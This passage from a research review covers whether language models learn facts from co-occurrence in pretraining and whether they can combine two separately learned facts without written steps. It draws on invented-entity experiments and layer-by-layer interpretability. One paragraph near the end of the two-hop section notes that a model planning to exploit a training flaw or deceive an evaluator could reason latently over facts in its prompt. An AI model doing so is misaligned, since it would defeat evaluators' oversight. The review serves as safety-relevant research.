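| Without sentences that mention both entities | 0.61% | 40.0% | 30.1% |
| Without sentences that mention the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% | 24.4% |
| Subject mentioned only in neutral sentences | 8.09% | 28.0% | 19.7% |
| Without randomly chosen sentences | 7.79% | 47.2% | 30.1% |

Deleting the sentences that mentioned both entities removed only about a third of the gain from training on Persian text, while deleting every sentence that mentioned the subject removed about two-thirds. Deleting random sentences that mentioned no subject or object from the test did no harm, so the losses came from what the deleted sentences contained, not from having less text.

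Oji and colleagues think the model learned many of the remaining facts from links across sentence boundaries. Suppose a document contains the sentences "Einstein moved to America in 1933. He died in Princeton." Neither sentence names both Einstein and Princeton, so the filter keeps both, and training can still link the two names. If this is right, the experiment removed only some of the relevant co-occurrence. They did not test this explanation by deleting whole documents.

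The model might also have known the remaining facts from English. The same English knowledge was available after every kind of deletion, but the model may need to see "Einstein" in Persian to connect the name with what it learned in English. Deleting every sentence with the name would break that connection.

To separate these explanations, Oji and colleagues looked at facts that the model got wrong in English. For these, accuracy in Persian was 30.1 per cent without the joint sentences and 24.4 per cent without any mention of the subject. This supports their interpretation, but the difference is between about 71 correct answers and 59.

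The neutral sentences, which mention the name without saying anything informative, were another attempt to separate the explanations. They lowered accuracy when the test used statements to complete, but when it used questions, accuracy was slightly higher with them than with the name deleted altogether. Neutral sentences also give the model little help in working out who the Persian name refers to, so they don't rule out a role for English.

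Facts were less likely to survive the removal of their subjects from the Persian text if those subjects were rare in English. Among facts that the model got right in English, it still got 41.5 per cent of those about internationally known subjects right in Persian, but only 25 per cent of those about subjects from the Persian-speaking world. A typical subject from the Persian-speaking world appeared 284 times in the English corpus, while a typical internationally known subject appeared 196,000 times. Removing co-occurrence in one language can therefore leave much of it intact in another.

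### A word association or a fact

Both of these experiments score a model by whether it prefers the right answer to other candidates. A model could pass such a test because it has learned that Paris goes with France, without learning that Paris is the capital. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, use two ratios to tell these apart:

comparison ratio = P(Paris | "The capital city of France is") / P(London | "The capital city of France is")

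negation ratio = P(Paris | "The capital city of France is") / P(Paris | "The capital city of France is not")

A model that has learned either the association or the fact should have a high comparison ratio. If it has learned only the association, its negation ratio will be close to 1, because "Paris" is about as likely after "is not" as after "is". If it has learned the fact, the negation ratio should also be well above 1.

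The test used invented countries, their capitals and the animals those cities were famous for. One set of training texts stated each fact directly in ten different ways, while the other referred to it indirectly. If it used real names, an indirect passage would describe London as red, Paris as green and Rome as blue, and then add that the capital of France is green.

An indirect passage mentions France and Paris together, so a count of documents mentioning both would include it. But it mentions London and Rome with France just as often, so the network can't pick out Paris from the names alone. To predict the last word, it has to use the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

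After further training on the direct statements, the models had high comparison ratios but negation ratios close to 1. After training on the indirect passages, both ratios were high. The difference also showed in what Llama 3, with eight billion weights, could do with the facts without writing out any steps:

| Task | Trained on direct statements | Trained on indirect references |
|---|---|---|
| Name a city's animal | 100% | 100% |
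| Choose the right answer from a list | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Name the city, given the animal | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Use the facts in a comparison, such as which city's animal runs faster | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Name the animal of a country's capital | 38.8% | 92.5% |

A simple question would not have shown any difference between the two models. A larger model with 70 billion weights did no better on the last task after training on direct statements, scoring 35.0 per cent.

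The two kinds of learning also changed different parts of the network. Zhang and colleagues undid the training layer by layer and checked which answers disappeared. After training on direct statements, the ability to answer simple questions depended mainly on the middle layers. The other abilities depended on the lowest third of the layers, whichever texts the model was trained on. When the researchers reset the upper two-thirds of the layers and trained on the direct statements again, accuracy on the last task rose from 38.8 to 51.2 per cent. This suggests that the association had kept the model from learning the fact, because the association already let the model predict the training text well enough.

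Direct statements helped more when the facts were real ones recently added to Wikipedia. The smaller Llama model's accuracy on questions that required several facts rose from 27.4 to 61.3 per cent after training on direct statements, and to 74.6 per cent after training on indirect references. The invented set was also very small, with 20 pairs of facts. These results show that the number of joint mentions is a poor predictor of whether a model can use a fact in further inferences. Because a common fact appears in thousands of different contexts during pretraining, some of which probably work like the indirect references, the results don't show that models learn only associations from ordinary text.

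### Training on text without names

Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, used a program to replace the names of people, places, organizations and other entities in the training text with labels such as PERSON184. A name kept the same label throughout a document, but the labels carried no information from one document to the next. The program left dates and numbers unchanged. It missed 10 to 13 per cent of mentions, mostly rare names, and descriptions such as "the 44th President" could still identify someone.

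A model with 1.7 billion weights answered 34.7 per cent of one set of factual questions correctly after reading ordinary text, but only 3.9 per cent after reading the anonymized version. On a combined score for two sets of questions, accuracy fell steadily as the researchers hid more of the names that the program had found:

| Share of detected names hidden in training | Accuracy without a reference text |
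|---|---|
| None | 34.1% |
| 50% | 20.9% |
| 75% | 9.0% |
| 100% | 2.9% |

The low scores probably reflect a real lack of knowledge, at least in part. They would be less informative if the questions hid the names too, as they did in the standard procedure, because nobody can say where PERSON184 was born without a reference text. But the questions probably included names, since a model trained on ordinary text first and anonymized text afterwards still scored 28.5 per cent, which would hardly be possible without them.

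The anonymized models kept their general ability to process language. They did slightly better than ordinary models at answering questions from a supplied passage, and better on tests of common sense. This fits the view that models can learn forms of inference from text without learning about particular entities. However, the intervention cannot isolate the effect of co-occurrence, because it removes single mentions of entities as well as joint ones. Cohen and colleagues also trained on at most 20 billion tokens, a small fraction of the amount used for current models.

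### Cause, sufficient condition or necessary condition

Co-occurrence is one reason models learn single facts. In *Rewriting History*, removing text that mentions a fact's two entities together made a model less likely to learn that fact, and adding such text made it more likely. Other facts were hardly affected.

Models did not learn some facts even after researchers added documents that mentioned both entities, so co-occurrence alone is not sufficient. Even with the complete Persian text, Oji and colleagues' model did not learn where people had died. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained on direct statements answered a simple question correctly but often could not use that answer for anything else.

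Whether a model needs co-occurrence to learn a fact depends on how much of its training data is considered. A model can learn a fact even if the latest stretch of training never mentions both entities together, and it can answer correctly in Persian even if no Persian sentence names both. Neither result shows that it could learn the fact if no document in its training data mentioned both.

*Under the Influence* comes closer to that test by training models with and without the text that supports the tested facts. Of the 3,221 facts tested for Wikipedia, the full model learned only 261 that the filtered model did not. For a general corpus, it learned only 52 of 601. But the filtered models could have guessed some answers because the test was multiple choice, and the full models may never have learned many of the facts.

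A perfect removal would leave no document that stated the fact, whether it referred to the entities by name, nickname or description. A model that still answered correctly more often than guessing could explain would have to infer the fact from the remaining documents.

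## Can a model combine two facts it met in separate documents?

Researchers can rarely be sure they have found every document that states a real fact, but they can be if they invent the facts and write the documents themselves. Suppose one document names an invented person's spouse, and another names the city where that spouse was born. If no document mentions both the person and the city, a model asked where the person's spouse was born can answer correctly only by combining the two facts or by guessing.

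Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran this experiment in *The Two-Hop Curse* and found that models failed completely. They later added an experiment in which a model succeeded, and retitled the paper *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*.

### Invented couples and their birthplaces

The researchers made up 693 sets of three names, such as Russ, Hay and Showing. Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. The names look odd because each had to be a single token.

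Each set allowed four kinds of question and answer. Two concerned a single fact. The other two asked where Russ's spouse was born, once with only the answer and once with the steps written out first. The researchers worded each of these in 30 ways, so that the models would learn the facts and not just particular sentences. They then split the sets into two groups:

| | 450 demonstrated sets | 243 test sets |
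|---|---|---|
| Single facts | Training | Training |
| Two-hop questions with written steps | Training | Test |
| Two-hop questions answered immediately | Training | Test |

This gave 68,580 training examples, of which 13,500 answered a two-hop question immediately. The demonstrated sets were meant to teach the models to go from a person to a spouse to a city, and the test sets measured whether they could then do this for other couples.

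Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on these examples. All four learned the single facts almost perfectly. They did well on the test questions when they wrote out the steps, but no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

Accuracy can hide partial success, for instance if a model ranks the right city second. For the two open models, Llama and Qwen, the researchers therefore also compared the probability of the right answer with that of answers taken at random from other test questions:

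loss advantage = average of −log P(random answer) − average of −log P(right answer)

A positive result would mean that the model at least leaned towards the right city. The result stayed close to zero throughout training.

A lack of knowledge can't explain this failure, because the same models could use the same facts when they wrote out the steps. The demonstrations made no difference either, since Llama 3's immediate answers were also at chance level when the researchers trained it only on single facts. They also tried making the network store the two facts in a helpful order and rewarding it for identifying the spouse internally, but neither helped.

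The result counts against the strongest form of the view that models learn general forms of inference from recurring patterns. On that view, 13,500 examples of the same step should have helped with couples outside the demonstrations. But these examples covered only 450 couples, which may be too few. Each spouse appeared in only two single facts and one two-hop question. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that this ratio may have made it easier for the models to memorize the demonstrated answers than to learn the step.

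### Both facts in one document

In their next experiment, Balesni and colleagues put both facts about a couple in the same training document, with the marriage before the birthplace, and kept everything else the same. Llama 3 then answered some of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out any steps.

It also answered some questions correctly without any fine-tuning when the prompt contained the facts, mixed in random order with facts about ten other couples. With both facts in the prompt, the model doesn't have to retrieve either from its weights.

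A model trained on documents that contain both facts may succeed without combining them. Such a document mentions only one city, Showing, so the model could learn to link Russ directly to Showing. That link alone would let it correctly answer any question about Russ that asks for a city, without using Hay.

In real documents, other text usually separates two related facts. To approximate this, the researchers put various distractors between the marriage and the birthplace:

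| Training documents | Accuracy of immediate answers | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both facts, one after the other | Above chance | Better than random |
| Couple's heights and hobbies in between | About the same | Better than random |
| Facts about 3 other couples mixed in | Lower, but above chance | Better than random |
| Facts about 10 other couples mixed in | Chance | Better than random |
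| Each fact in its own document | Chance | No better than random |

Even when a document describes several couples and mentions several cities, a model could beat chance without combining facts, by linking Russ equally to every city in the document. With three other couples it would be right one time in four, and with ten, one time in eleven, which are both much better than choosing at random among all the cities in the test. A fairer comparison would be with a random choice among the cities in the same document. Another useful test would be to add Russ's own birthplace to the document. A model that relied on a direct link would often confuse the two cities, while a model that combined the facts should not.

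The experiment partly supports the co-occurrence view, since moving the same facts into one document was enough to turn failure into partial success. But it also suggests that counting shared documents can lead us to overestimate what a model will learn from them. The documents about eleven couples each mention both Russ and Showing, but training on them left accuracy at chance.

### One invented fact and one real fact

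Balesni and colleagues then tested whether a model could combine an invented fact with one it had learned in pretraining. They created 17 small datasets that linked fictional people to real things. One fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. Llama 3 8B had already learned that Martin Odersky created Scala, so the researchers could ask it for the creator of Nadia's favourite language. Because Nadia is fictional, no pretraining document could have mentioned her with Odersky.

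After fine-tuning, the model recalled over 99 per cent of the invented facts and about 65 per cent of the real ones. It answered roughly 20 per cent of the two-hop questions correctly without writing any steps. If it needed to know both the invented fact and the real one to answer correctly, it combined the facts it knew about 31 per cent of the time (0.20 / (0.99 × 0.65)). The fine-tuning contained no two-hop questions, so the model must already have been able to combine facts this way.

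Accuracy varied greatly with what kind of thing linked the two facts. Each dataset had only about 20 invented facts, so the figures for single categories are rough. Balesni and colleagues argue that no shortcut could produce above-chance accuracy here. Their argument is convincing for favourite programming languages, but less so for countries of birth. Virtanen is a common Finnish surname, for example, so if the invented birthplaces match the names, a model might guess facts about Finland from the name alone.

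This experiment undermined the original title. In the first version, the researchers had called the complete failure to combine separately learned facts the "Two-Hop Curse" and conjectured that it affected current language models in general. To support this, they had tested nine well-known models on real facts, using questions such as who founded a particular band's record label. Without writing out steps, the models got every answer wrong in more than half of the question categories, even though they knew both facts. The researchers suspected that the successes came from memorized answers and from facts that appeared in the same document.

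The researchers later attached a notice to the first version, warning that new research had produced contradictory evidence. The revised version concludes that models can combine two separately learned facts if they learned one of them naturally in pretraining. It also warns that both positive and negative results may depend on the test's design.

The revision doesn't explain why one real fact makes such a difference. In its preliminary experiments, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the use of paraphrases did not account for it. The bridge entities also differ in how often, and in how many ways, the model had encountered them. Hay appears in two facts, while Scala appears in many documents about many subjects.

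### People who appeared in two-hop statements

Karmim and colleagues varied what pretraining contained about each person. They invented short biographies of 100,000 people, with details such as birthday, university and employer. Each person also had one friend and one enemy. A typical two-hop question was "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?", which doesn't name the friend, Thierry.

They divided the people into an exposed population and a held-out population. Pretraining included single facts about everyone, but two-hop statements only about the exposed population. Friends and enemies always came from the same population, so nobody in the held-out population appeared in a two-hop statement, even as somebody's friend.

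The researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, with 124 million weights in the main experiments. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about three-quarters of the exposed people and tested them on the remaining quarter and on the held-out population. Without any two-hop statements in pretraining, the models recalled single facts almost perfectly but correctly answered only about 1 per cent of two-hop questions about held-out people. Adding two-hop questions to the fine-tuning raised two-hop accuracy to 8 per cent for the exposed population but did not improve it for the held-out population.

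They tried nine ways of adding text to pretraining. Some used ordinary sentences and some used a structured format of subject, relation and object. Some named the bridge entity and others left it out. One format added only single facts and had no effect on two-hop accuracy, and another combined everything and did slightly worse than the best. These are the other seven:

| Two-hop statements in pretraining | Exposed people | Held-out people |
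|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the bridge | 2% | 2% |
| Structured statements that name the bridge | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that omit the bridge | 54% | 1% |
| Structured statements that omit the bridge | 71% | 1% |
| Both kinds of sentence | 68% | 1% |
| Both kinds of structured statement | 69% | 1% |
| All four kinds | 76% | 1% |

The first two rows don't fit the co-occurrence view well. A statement that Zinedine's friend Thierry was born on a certain date mentions Zinedine together with the date, yet such statements didn't help, probably because the network can predict the date from Thierry's name without using Zinedine's. When the statement leaves Thierry out, the network has to connect Zinedine to the date in some other way. What a model learns from seeing two things mentioned together therefore seems to depend on what else the text contains.

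Forgotten facts don't explain the failure on held-out people. Some formats did make the GPT-2 models forget many single facts about these people, because two-hop text took up 70 per cent of the mixture. But in a repeat of the experiment with a Llama-style network of similar size, one format gave 99 per cent accuracy on those single facts and only 1 per cent on two-hop questions. With the best format, this network reached 78 per cent accuracy for exposed people.

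These high scores are weak evidence that the models combined facts. The people in the test questions were absent from fine-tuning, but pretraining had already included two-hop statements about them. If one of those statements gave the birthday of Zinedine's friend, the model could recall the answer directly. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models probably learned associations for particular people instead of a reusable way of combining facts. No model got more than 2 per cent of three-hop questions right.

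Karmim and colleagues consider exposure to two-hop statements necessary for latent inference, and argue that larger models would not change this because extra weights can't supply missing training examples. They tested scale only up to 774 million weights, and without the added two-hop statements. They used only two relations between people and a single ratio of two-hop text to ordinary biographies. They leave open whether long natural documents, which often mention several related facts, could have the same effect as explicit two-hop statements. Balesni and colleagues saw a gain when facts shared a document, which suggests that long documents might have this effect, at least for facts close together.

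### Which of the two facts needs practice

Because people in the held-out population had only held-out friends, the experiment can't show which half of the inference failed. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* separates the halves, using meaningless symbols instead of biographies. The researchers trained a network with eight layers on every single fact, but used only some of those facts in two-hop examples. They then tested the network on new combinations:

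| First fact appeared in two-hop examples | Second fact appeared in two-hop examples | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training |
| No | Yes | Improved later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

The network could use a fact it had only seen alone as the first half of an inference, but not as the second. This matches the results of Balesni and colleagues surprisingly well. The network that learned about Nadia had to use a fact about Scala as the second half, and ordinary text may often use such facts that way. For example, an article about a piece of software might mention the creator of the language it was written in. By contrast, the training text never used Hay's birthplace that way. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since it depends on what Llama 3's pretraining documents contain.

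*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* compares how much information networks of different sizes can store. Its results support the idea that a network has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions immediately, but only once if it writes out the steps. If so, a fact learned as the answer to one question would not automatically be available as a step towards answering another.

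The limit may also depend on the network's design and on which tokens it is trained to predict. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that a standard transformer answered almost no two-hop questions if the bridge entity had not appeared in any two-hop training example. They built three networks that process the input twice and carry the bridge entity from the first pass to the second. Two of these answered such questions almost perfectly when trained to predict only the final answers. When they were trained to predict every token, as ordinary language models are, their accuracy rose and then fell.

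### Several documents in one training sequence

Two facts can be in different documents and still appear in the same training sequence, because developers pack documents together. Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, tested whether this helps. They continued to train existing models on Wikipedia articles from two sets of questions, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Each question draws on more than one article and comes with a list of relevant and irrelevant ones. The researchers packed articles from the same list together and compared this with giving each article its own sequence:

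| Model | Question set | Correct with one article per sequence | Best result with packing | Articles per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | HotpotQA | 58.6% | 64.6% | 4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 69.8% | 76.9% | 6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HotpotQA | 56.7% | 68.6% | 2 or 4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 62.3% | 79.2% | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 64.3% | 72.3% | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 66.5% | 77.8% | 2 |

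The two smaller models generally did best with four to six articles per sequence. The largest model was tested only with two. With ten articles, Gemma's accuracy on HotpotQA fell to 57.7 per cent, slightly below its score without packing.

The models write out the articles they recall before answering, so their inferences are not latent in the sense used here. Prato and colleagues call this latent multi-hop reasoning because the models answer from memory. Much of the gain may come from better recall. For Llama 3.2 3B on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the share of correctly named articles whose content was wrong fell from 22 to 5 per cent when sequences held two articles. The study is therefore evidence about how models learn from several documents, but not about whether they can combine facts without writing them down.

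The benefit of packing two articles into each sequence depended largely on letting the network use one article while it predicted the next. Without packing, Gemma's accuracy on HotpotQA was 58.6 per cent in one setting and 60.1 per cent in another. Packing raised it to 63.7 and 65.7 per cent with this cross-document attention, but only to 61.2 and 60.3 per cent without it. Removing the attention therefore eliminated about half of the gain in the first setting and nearly all of it in the second.

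Packing also helped only when the pairs of articles changed. Accuracy was 63.7 per cent when articles were paired anew before each pass, compared with 57.0 per cent when the same two stayed together in the same order throughout training. Varied contexts may help the model store an article in a form it can use elsewhere, which would also fit the finding that it did better with real facts than with invented ones.

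Ordinary pretraining may not bring the same benefit, because these sequences held related articles from lists made for particular questions. If two articles on a list of ten are relevant, random pairing puts them together in about one pass out of nine, so the two facts sometimes appeared in the same sequence. Some of the gain might also come from extra training, since Gemma's HotpotQA training levelled off after 1.6 million copies of articles without packing, but after 2.8 million with four articles per sequence.

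### Two hops with the facts in the prompt

*Physics of Language Models* tests whether ordinary pretraining teaches a model to join two facts at all. The test puts the facts in the prompt so that the model doesn't have to retrieve them from its weights. The prompt lists the birth years of three people, then three more people who were each born in the same year as one of the first three. The model has to give the birth year of someone in the second group. If Ann was born in 1987 and Bob was born in the same year as Ann, the model should give 1987 for Bob.

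Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3 per cent of the time. Across models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, trained on at least a trillion tokens of web text, nearly all scored within five points of this. Only the largest transformers did better, getting about half right. Two other features of the results make the failure more striking:

- Every model answered at least 99.1 per cent of questions correctly when the prompt stated the birth year directly.
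- The whole two-hop prompt is only about 100 tokens long, so the models did not have to search through much text.

The models could therefore find a stated fact but not follow one extra link. Other wordings and other kinds of fact didn't help.

These models had been pretrained but not trained further on instructions or reasoning. Llama 3 8B has no more weights than the largest of them, but it did better in the prompt test by Balesni and colleagues, possibly because it had been trained to follow instructions and pretrained for much longer. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, who ran the study, recommends adding simple two-hop examples to pretraining well before the trillionth token. If this works for new names and facts, it would support the idea that models learn such steps from patterns in text.

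Much larger models can reliably join two facts in a prompt, at least in familiar forms. The DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models that Detkov and colleagues tested answered every two-hop question correctly. Kimi's accuracy was 99 per cent with three hops, then fell to 81 per cent with four, 58 per cent with five and 29 per cent with six.

When the prompts used real names instead of invented ones, the three models answered 36 to 71 per cent of six-hop questions correctly. They answered 4 to 29 per cent correctly with invented names, and 2 to 6 per cent when relying on memory alone. The models therefore did better when they had the facts both in the prompt and in memory than when they had them in only one. They may have used what they remembered to skip some steps.

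Detkov and colleagues also gave the models a more abstract task. The prompt listed the connections in a random network of 50 to 60 points, and the model had to name a point exactly two steps from a given start. The three models named a direct neighbour correctly 99 to 100 per cent of the time, but a point two steps away only 9 to 40 per cent of the time. This task is harder than following a chain of facts, because the model must also exclude points it could reach in one step. Still, the result shows that models can succeed with familiar relations, such as directors and birth years, without having a general ability to follow two links.

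### Failures on invented facts and successes on famous ones

A single model can fail in this way and still combine some real facts. GPT-4o did no better than chance on the invented couples, but in the tests by Yang and colleagues it usually succeeded when a country linked two real facts and rarely when a year did. The network was essentially the same in all these cases, so much of the difference must come from the facts and how the model learned them.

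This fits Yang and colleagues' suggestion that ordinary text often combines facts about a country, which would train a model to use one of them to predict another. An invented person, by contrast, appears only in a few rewordings of one or two facts. If this explanation is right, a model can combine two facts that never appear in the same document, as long as its training text combined each of them, and especially the second, with other facts.

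The explanation is also compatible with the claim by Karmim and colleagues that exposure is necessary. They count a person as exposed if that person appeared in any two-hop statement, as nearly every famous person must have. A model's success on questions about Nikola Tesla therefore doesn't refute their claim, even if no document linked his age at death to an element.

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro do much better than GPT-4 on the same questions, so the facts being combined can't fully explain performance. Part of the gain could come from knowledge of more facts, larger networks, different designs or training on similar puzzles.

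The experiments with invented facts also don't settle what larger models can do. Karmim and colleagues used networks far smaller than any leading model, and Balesni and colleagues leave the effect of scale open. Their result for GPT-4o is particularly hard to interpret. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o mini even when writing out the steps, possibly because it learned the new facts in a less usable form through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

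A more informative test would be to teach a recent leading model two invented facts in separate documents. If the model could combine them without any related two-hop examples, exposure would not be necessary for that model. If it failed but could still combine famous facts, the case that exposure is necessary would be much stronger. The researchers would need to control how many different documents mention the bridge entity, since a model might be able to combine facts through Hay only after training on a hundred varied articles about Hay's life.

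A model's failure to combine facts it learned from separate documents offers limited reassurance about safety. Balesni and colleagues point out that a model planning to exploit a flaw in its training, or to deceive an evaluator, might have most of the relevant facts in its prompt and might know them much better than it knows a piece of trivia. These are the conditions in which current models are most likely to combine facts without writing out the steps.

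## How two facts are joined, or fail to be joined, inside the network

Llama 3 8B could combine an invented fact about Nadia with a real one about Scala, but it couldn't combine two invented facts about Russ and Hay. It had learned the facts in both cases, so the difference must come from how the network retrieves and connects them. Researchers have studied this by reading the hidden states of ordinary language models. They have also trained small networks from scratch on invented facts, so they can control which facts appear in combination during training.

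### A fact stored in the wrong layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process a prompt layer by layer. Each layer receives the hidden states from the layer below, adds information and passes them up. A layer can use attention to copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and it can add facts stored in its own weights. In an ordinary transformer, no information returns to a lower layer while the network computes the next token.

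Imagine a network with eight layers that has to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Layer 3 stores the fact that Lennon performed the song. Whether the network can answer depends on which layer stores the fact about his marriage:

| Layer | Marriage stored in layer 6 | Marriage stored in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nothing relevant happens | The fact is here, but the network has not yet retrieved Lennon |
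| 3 | Retrieves Lennon | Retrieves Lennon |
| 4–5 | Attention copies Lennon to the last token | Attention copies Lennon to the last token |
| 6 | Retrieves Ono | Has no fact about Lennon's marriage |
| 8 | Outputs "Yoko Ono" | Outputs something else |

The network in the last column still stores the fact that Lennon married Ono. If the prompt is "The spouse of John Lennon is", Lennon's name is available from the first layer, so layer 2 can supply Ono. Writing out the steps also works because the written name re-enters the network at the first layer. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) use the same example in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* and point out that nothing guarantees the second fact will be stored where the network can reach it in time.

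Biran and colleagues looked for this sequence in six real models using Patchscopes, a technique that inserts a hidden state into an unrelated prompt to see what it represents. When LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable at the end of the song's name around layer 8, on average. The answer became readable at the last token around layer 17. Blocking attention between the two tokens, along with other tests, suggested that information about the bridge passed between them around layer 15.

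They then compared these questions with ones that the model got wrong even though it knew both facts. If the bridge appears too late, the network may already have passed the layers that store the second fact. To test this, they took the hidden state at the end of the song's name from one layer, put it back in at an earlier layer and let the network continue. This technique, called back-patching, gives the lower layers a second chance to use the bridge:

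| Model | Layers | Bridge first readable, right answers | Bridge first readable, wrong answers | Wrong answers that back-patching could correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | Layer 8.9 | Layer 9.1 | 41% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | Layer 7.7 | Layer 7.4 | 32% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | Layer 8.9 | Layer 11.9 | 39% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | Layer 27.1 | Layer 29.2 | 57% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | Layer 5.4 | Layer 4.9 | 66% |
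| Pythia 12B | 36 | Layer 5.0 | Layer 6.3 | 63% |

The timing alone is weak evidence. The bridge appeared later for wrong answers in four models but slightly earlier in the other two, and only LLaMA 3 8B showed a large difference relative to its depth. Back-patching is better evidence because it changes the computation. However, a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a network with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, so some corrections could have happened by chance. Repeating the test with hidden states from unrelated questions would show how many did.

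### Answers that appear before the bridge

The tidy sequence becomes less clear when questions need more than two facts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops. These are the average layers at which entities first became readable in Llama 3 8B, for questions it answered correctly:

| Number of hops | First bridge, at the subject's name | Final answer, at the last token |
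|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

In two-hop questions, the bridge appears before the answer, as Biran and colleagues found. In four-hop questions, the answer appears before the first bridge, which shouldn't happen if the network works through the chain one fact at a time. GPT-J was an exception, as its answer to a four-hop question appeared at about layer 9, after the first bridge at about layer 5.

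Liu and colleagues suggest that the lower layers recall many possible entities at once, and that attention in the upper layers then selects the answer. To test whether what the lower layers recall affects the answer, they scrambled the subject's name and recorded the resulting hidden states. They then inserted these states one at a time into a normal run and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, lower-layer states at the last few tokens had more effect than those at the subject, especially on questions with more hops. In Llama 3 8B, they had much less effect than those at the subject.

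Llama 3 8B is also the model in which the order reversed most clearly, so its early traces of the answer may contribute little to its output and could come from an association between the answer and the question's wording. The study gives good reason to doubt that models reach every correct answer to a long question by working through the facts in order, but it doesn't overturn that sequence for two-hop questions.

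### Combining facts long after memorizing them

Researchers can't use real models to study how a network first learns to combine facts, because the training text is too large and varied. Most of the controlled experiments follow a design from Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They invented 2,000 entities and gave each one 20 random facts. They then trained an eight-layer network on all of these facts and on two-hop examples built from 95 per cent of them, keeping some combinations back for testing.

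After about 14,000 steps, the network got over 99 per cent of the training examples right, but at most 9 per cent of the new combinations. After roughly 50 times as many steps, it answered the new combinations almost perfectly. This delayed jump from memorizing to generalizing is called grokking. Even after two million steps, the network had not learned to combine facts from the remaining 5 per cent, which it had seen only individually.

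The speed of learning depended on the ratio of two-hop examples to single facts:

φ = number of two-hop training examples / number of single facts used in them

At φ = 18, the network reached 96.7 per cent accuracy on new combinations before it had finished memorizing its training data. Adding more entities while keeping φ the same did not have this effect. Wang and colleagues explain this by counting how many facts the network has to store under each strategy. With S single facts, memorizing everything takes S × (1 + φ) entries. A network that combines facts needs one copy of each fact in its lower layers and another in its upper layers for each fact used as the second hop. It therefore stores at most 2 × S entries.

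In their main experiment, S was 38,000 and φ was 7.2, so memorizing required 311,600 entries and combining required at most 76,000. They used weight decay, which shrinks the weights throughout training and so favours solutions that store less. At φ = 1, the two strategies could need the same number of entries, which would leave little pressure to combine.

The need for a second copy also explains why the network fails on the last 5 per cent. Nothing in training pushes the network to store a fact in its upper layers if that fact never serves as a second hop. Wang and colleagues found that, for these questions, the network retrieved the bridge by layer 5 but then couldn't retrieve the answer.

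Comparisons don't have this problem. When the researchers trained a network to judge which of two entities had the higher value for some attribute, such as age, it also succeeded with facts it had never seen in a comparison. It could retrieve both values in parallel in the lower layers and compare them in the upper ones, so it needed to store each fact only once. Whether a model needs to have seen a fact combined with others in training therefore depends on the kind of inference.

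Ordinary text may contain too few combined facts to produce this change. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found φ is often too low in natural text, and that adding synthetic two-hop facts can raise it enough. But φ is an average over a whole dataset, so a corpus with a low φ could still combine facts about France thousands of times and never combine facts about an obscure village.

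### Why the second fact needs practice

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, kept certain facts out of the second half of two-hop training examples, though the network still saw them alone and as the first half. The network then failed only on questions that needed those facts second. Among the facts that did appear second, it learned to use the more frequent ones sooner. It could even learn to answer new combinations of facts when trained only on two-hop examples, though this took longer.

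*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* looked inside a network that had seen some facts only on their own and could use them as the first step of an inference but not as the second. The researchers used the same number of facts as Wang and colleagues and kept 2,000 of them out of the two-hop training examples. They then tested the network on two-hop questions in which the first fact, the second, both or neither came from those 2,000.

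To explain why the first step generalizes, the researchers tested whether the network represents an entity the same way however it identifies that entity. In the Lennon example, this would mean replacing the hidden state at layer 5 after "the performer of Imagine" with the state after "the author of In His Own Write", a book by Lennon. If both states represent Lennon in the same form, the network should still answer "Yoko Ono".

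Early in training, this replacement usually led to a wrong answer. It began to work for facts used in two-hop examples at about the time the network started to answer new combinations of those facts. It began to work for set-aside facts later, when the network learned to use them as the first step. Putting random noise in the same place made the network fail, so the answer depended on that state.

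When a set-aside fact is the second step, the upper layers have to retrieve it, which training on single facts never trains them to do. When the prompt is for the spouse of John Lennon, the lower layers have retrieved Ono by layer 5, and the upper layers only need to turn this into the right word. When the prompt is for the spouse of the performer of Imagine, layer 5 holds Lennon, and the upper layers have to get from Lennon to Ono.

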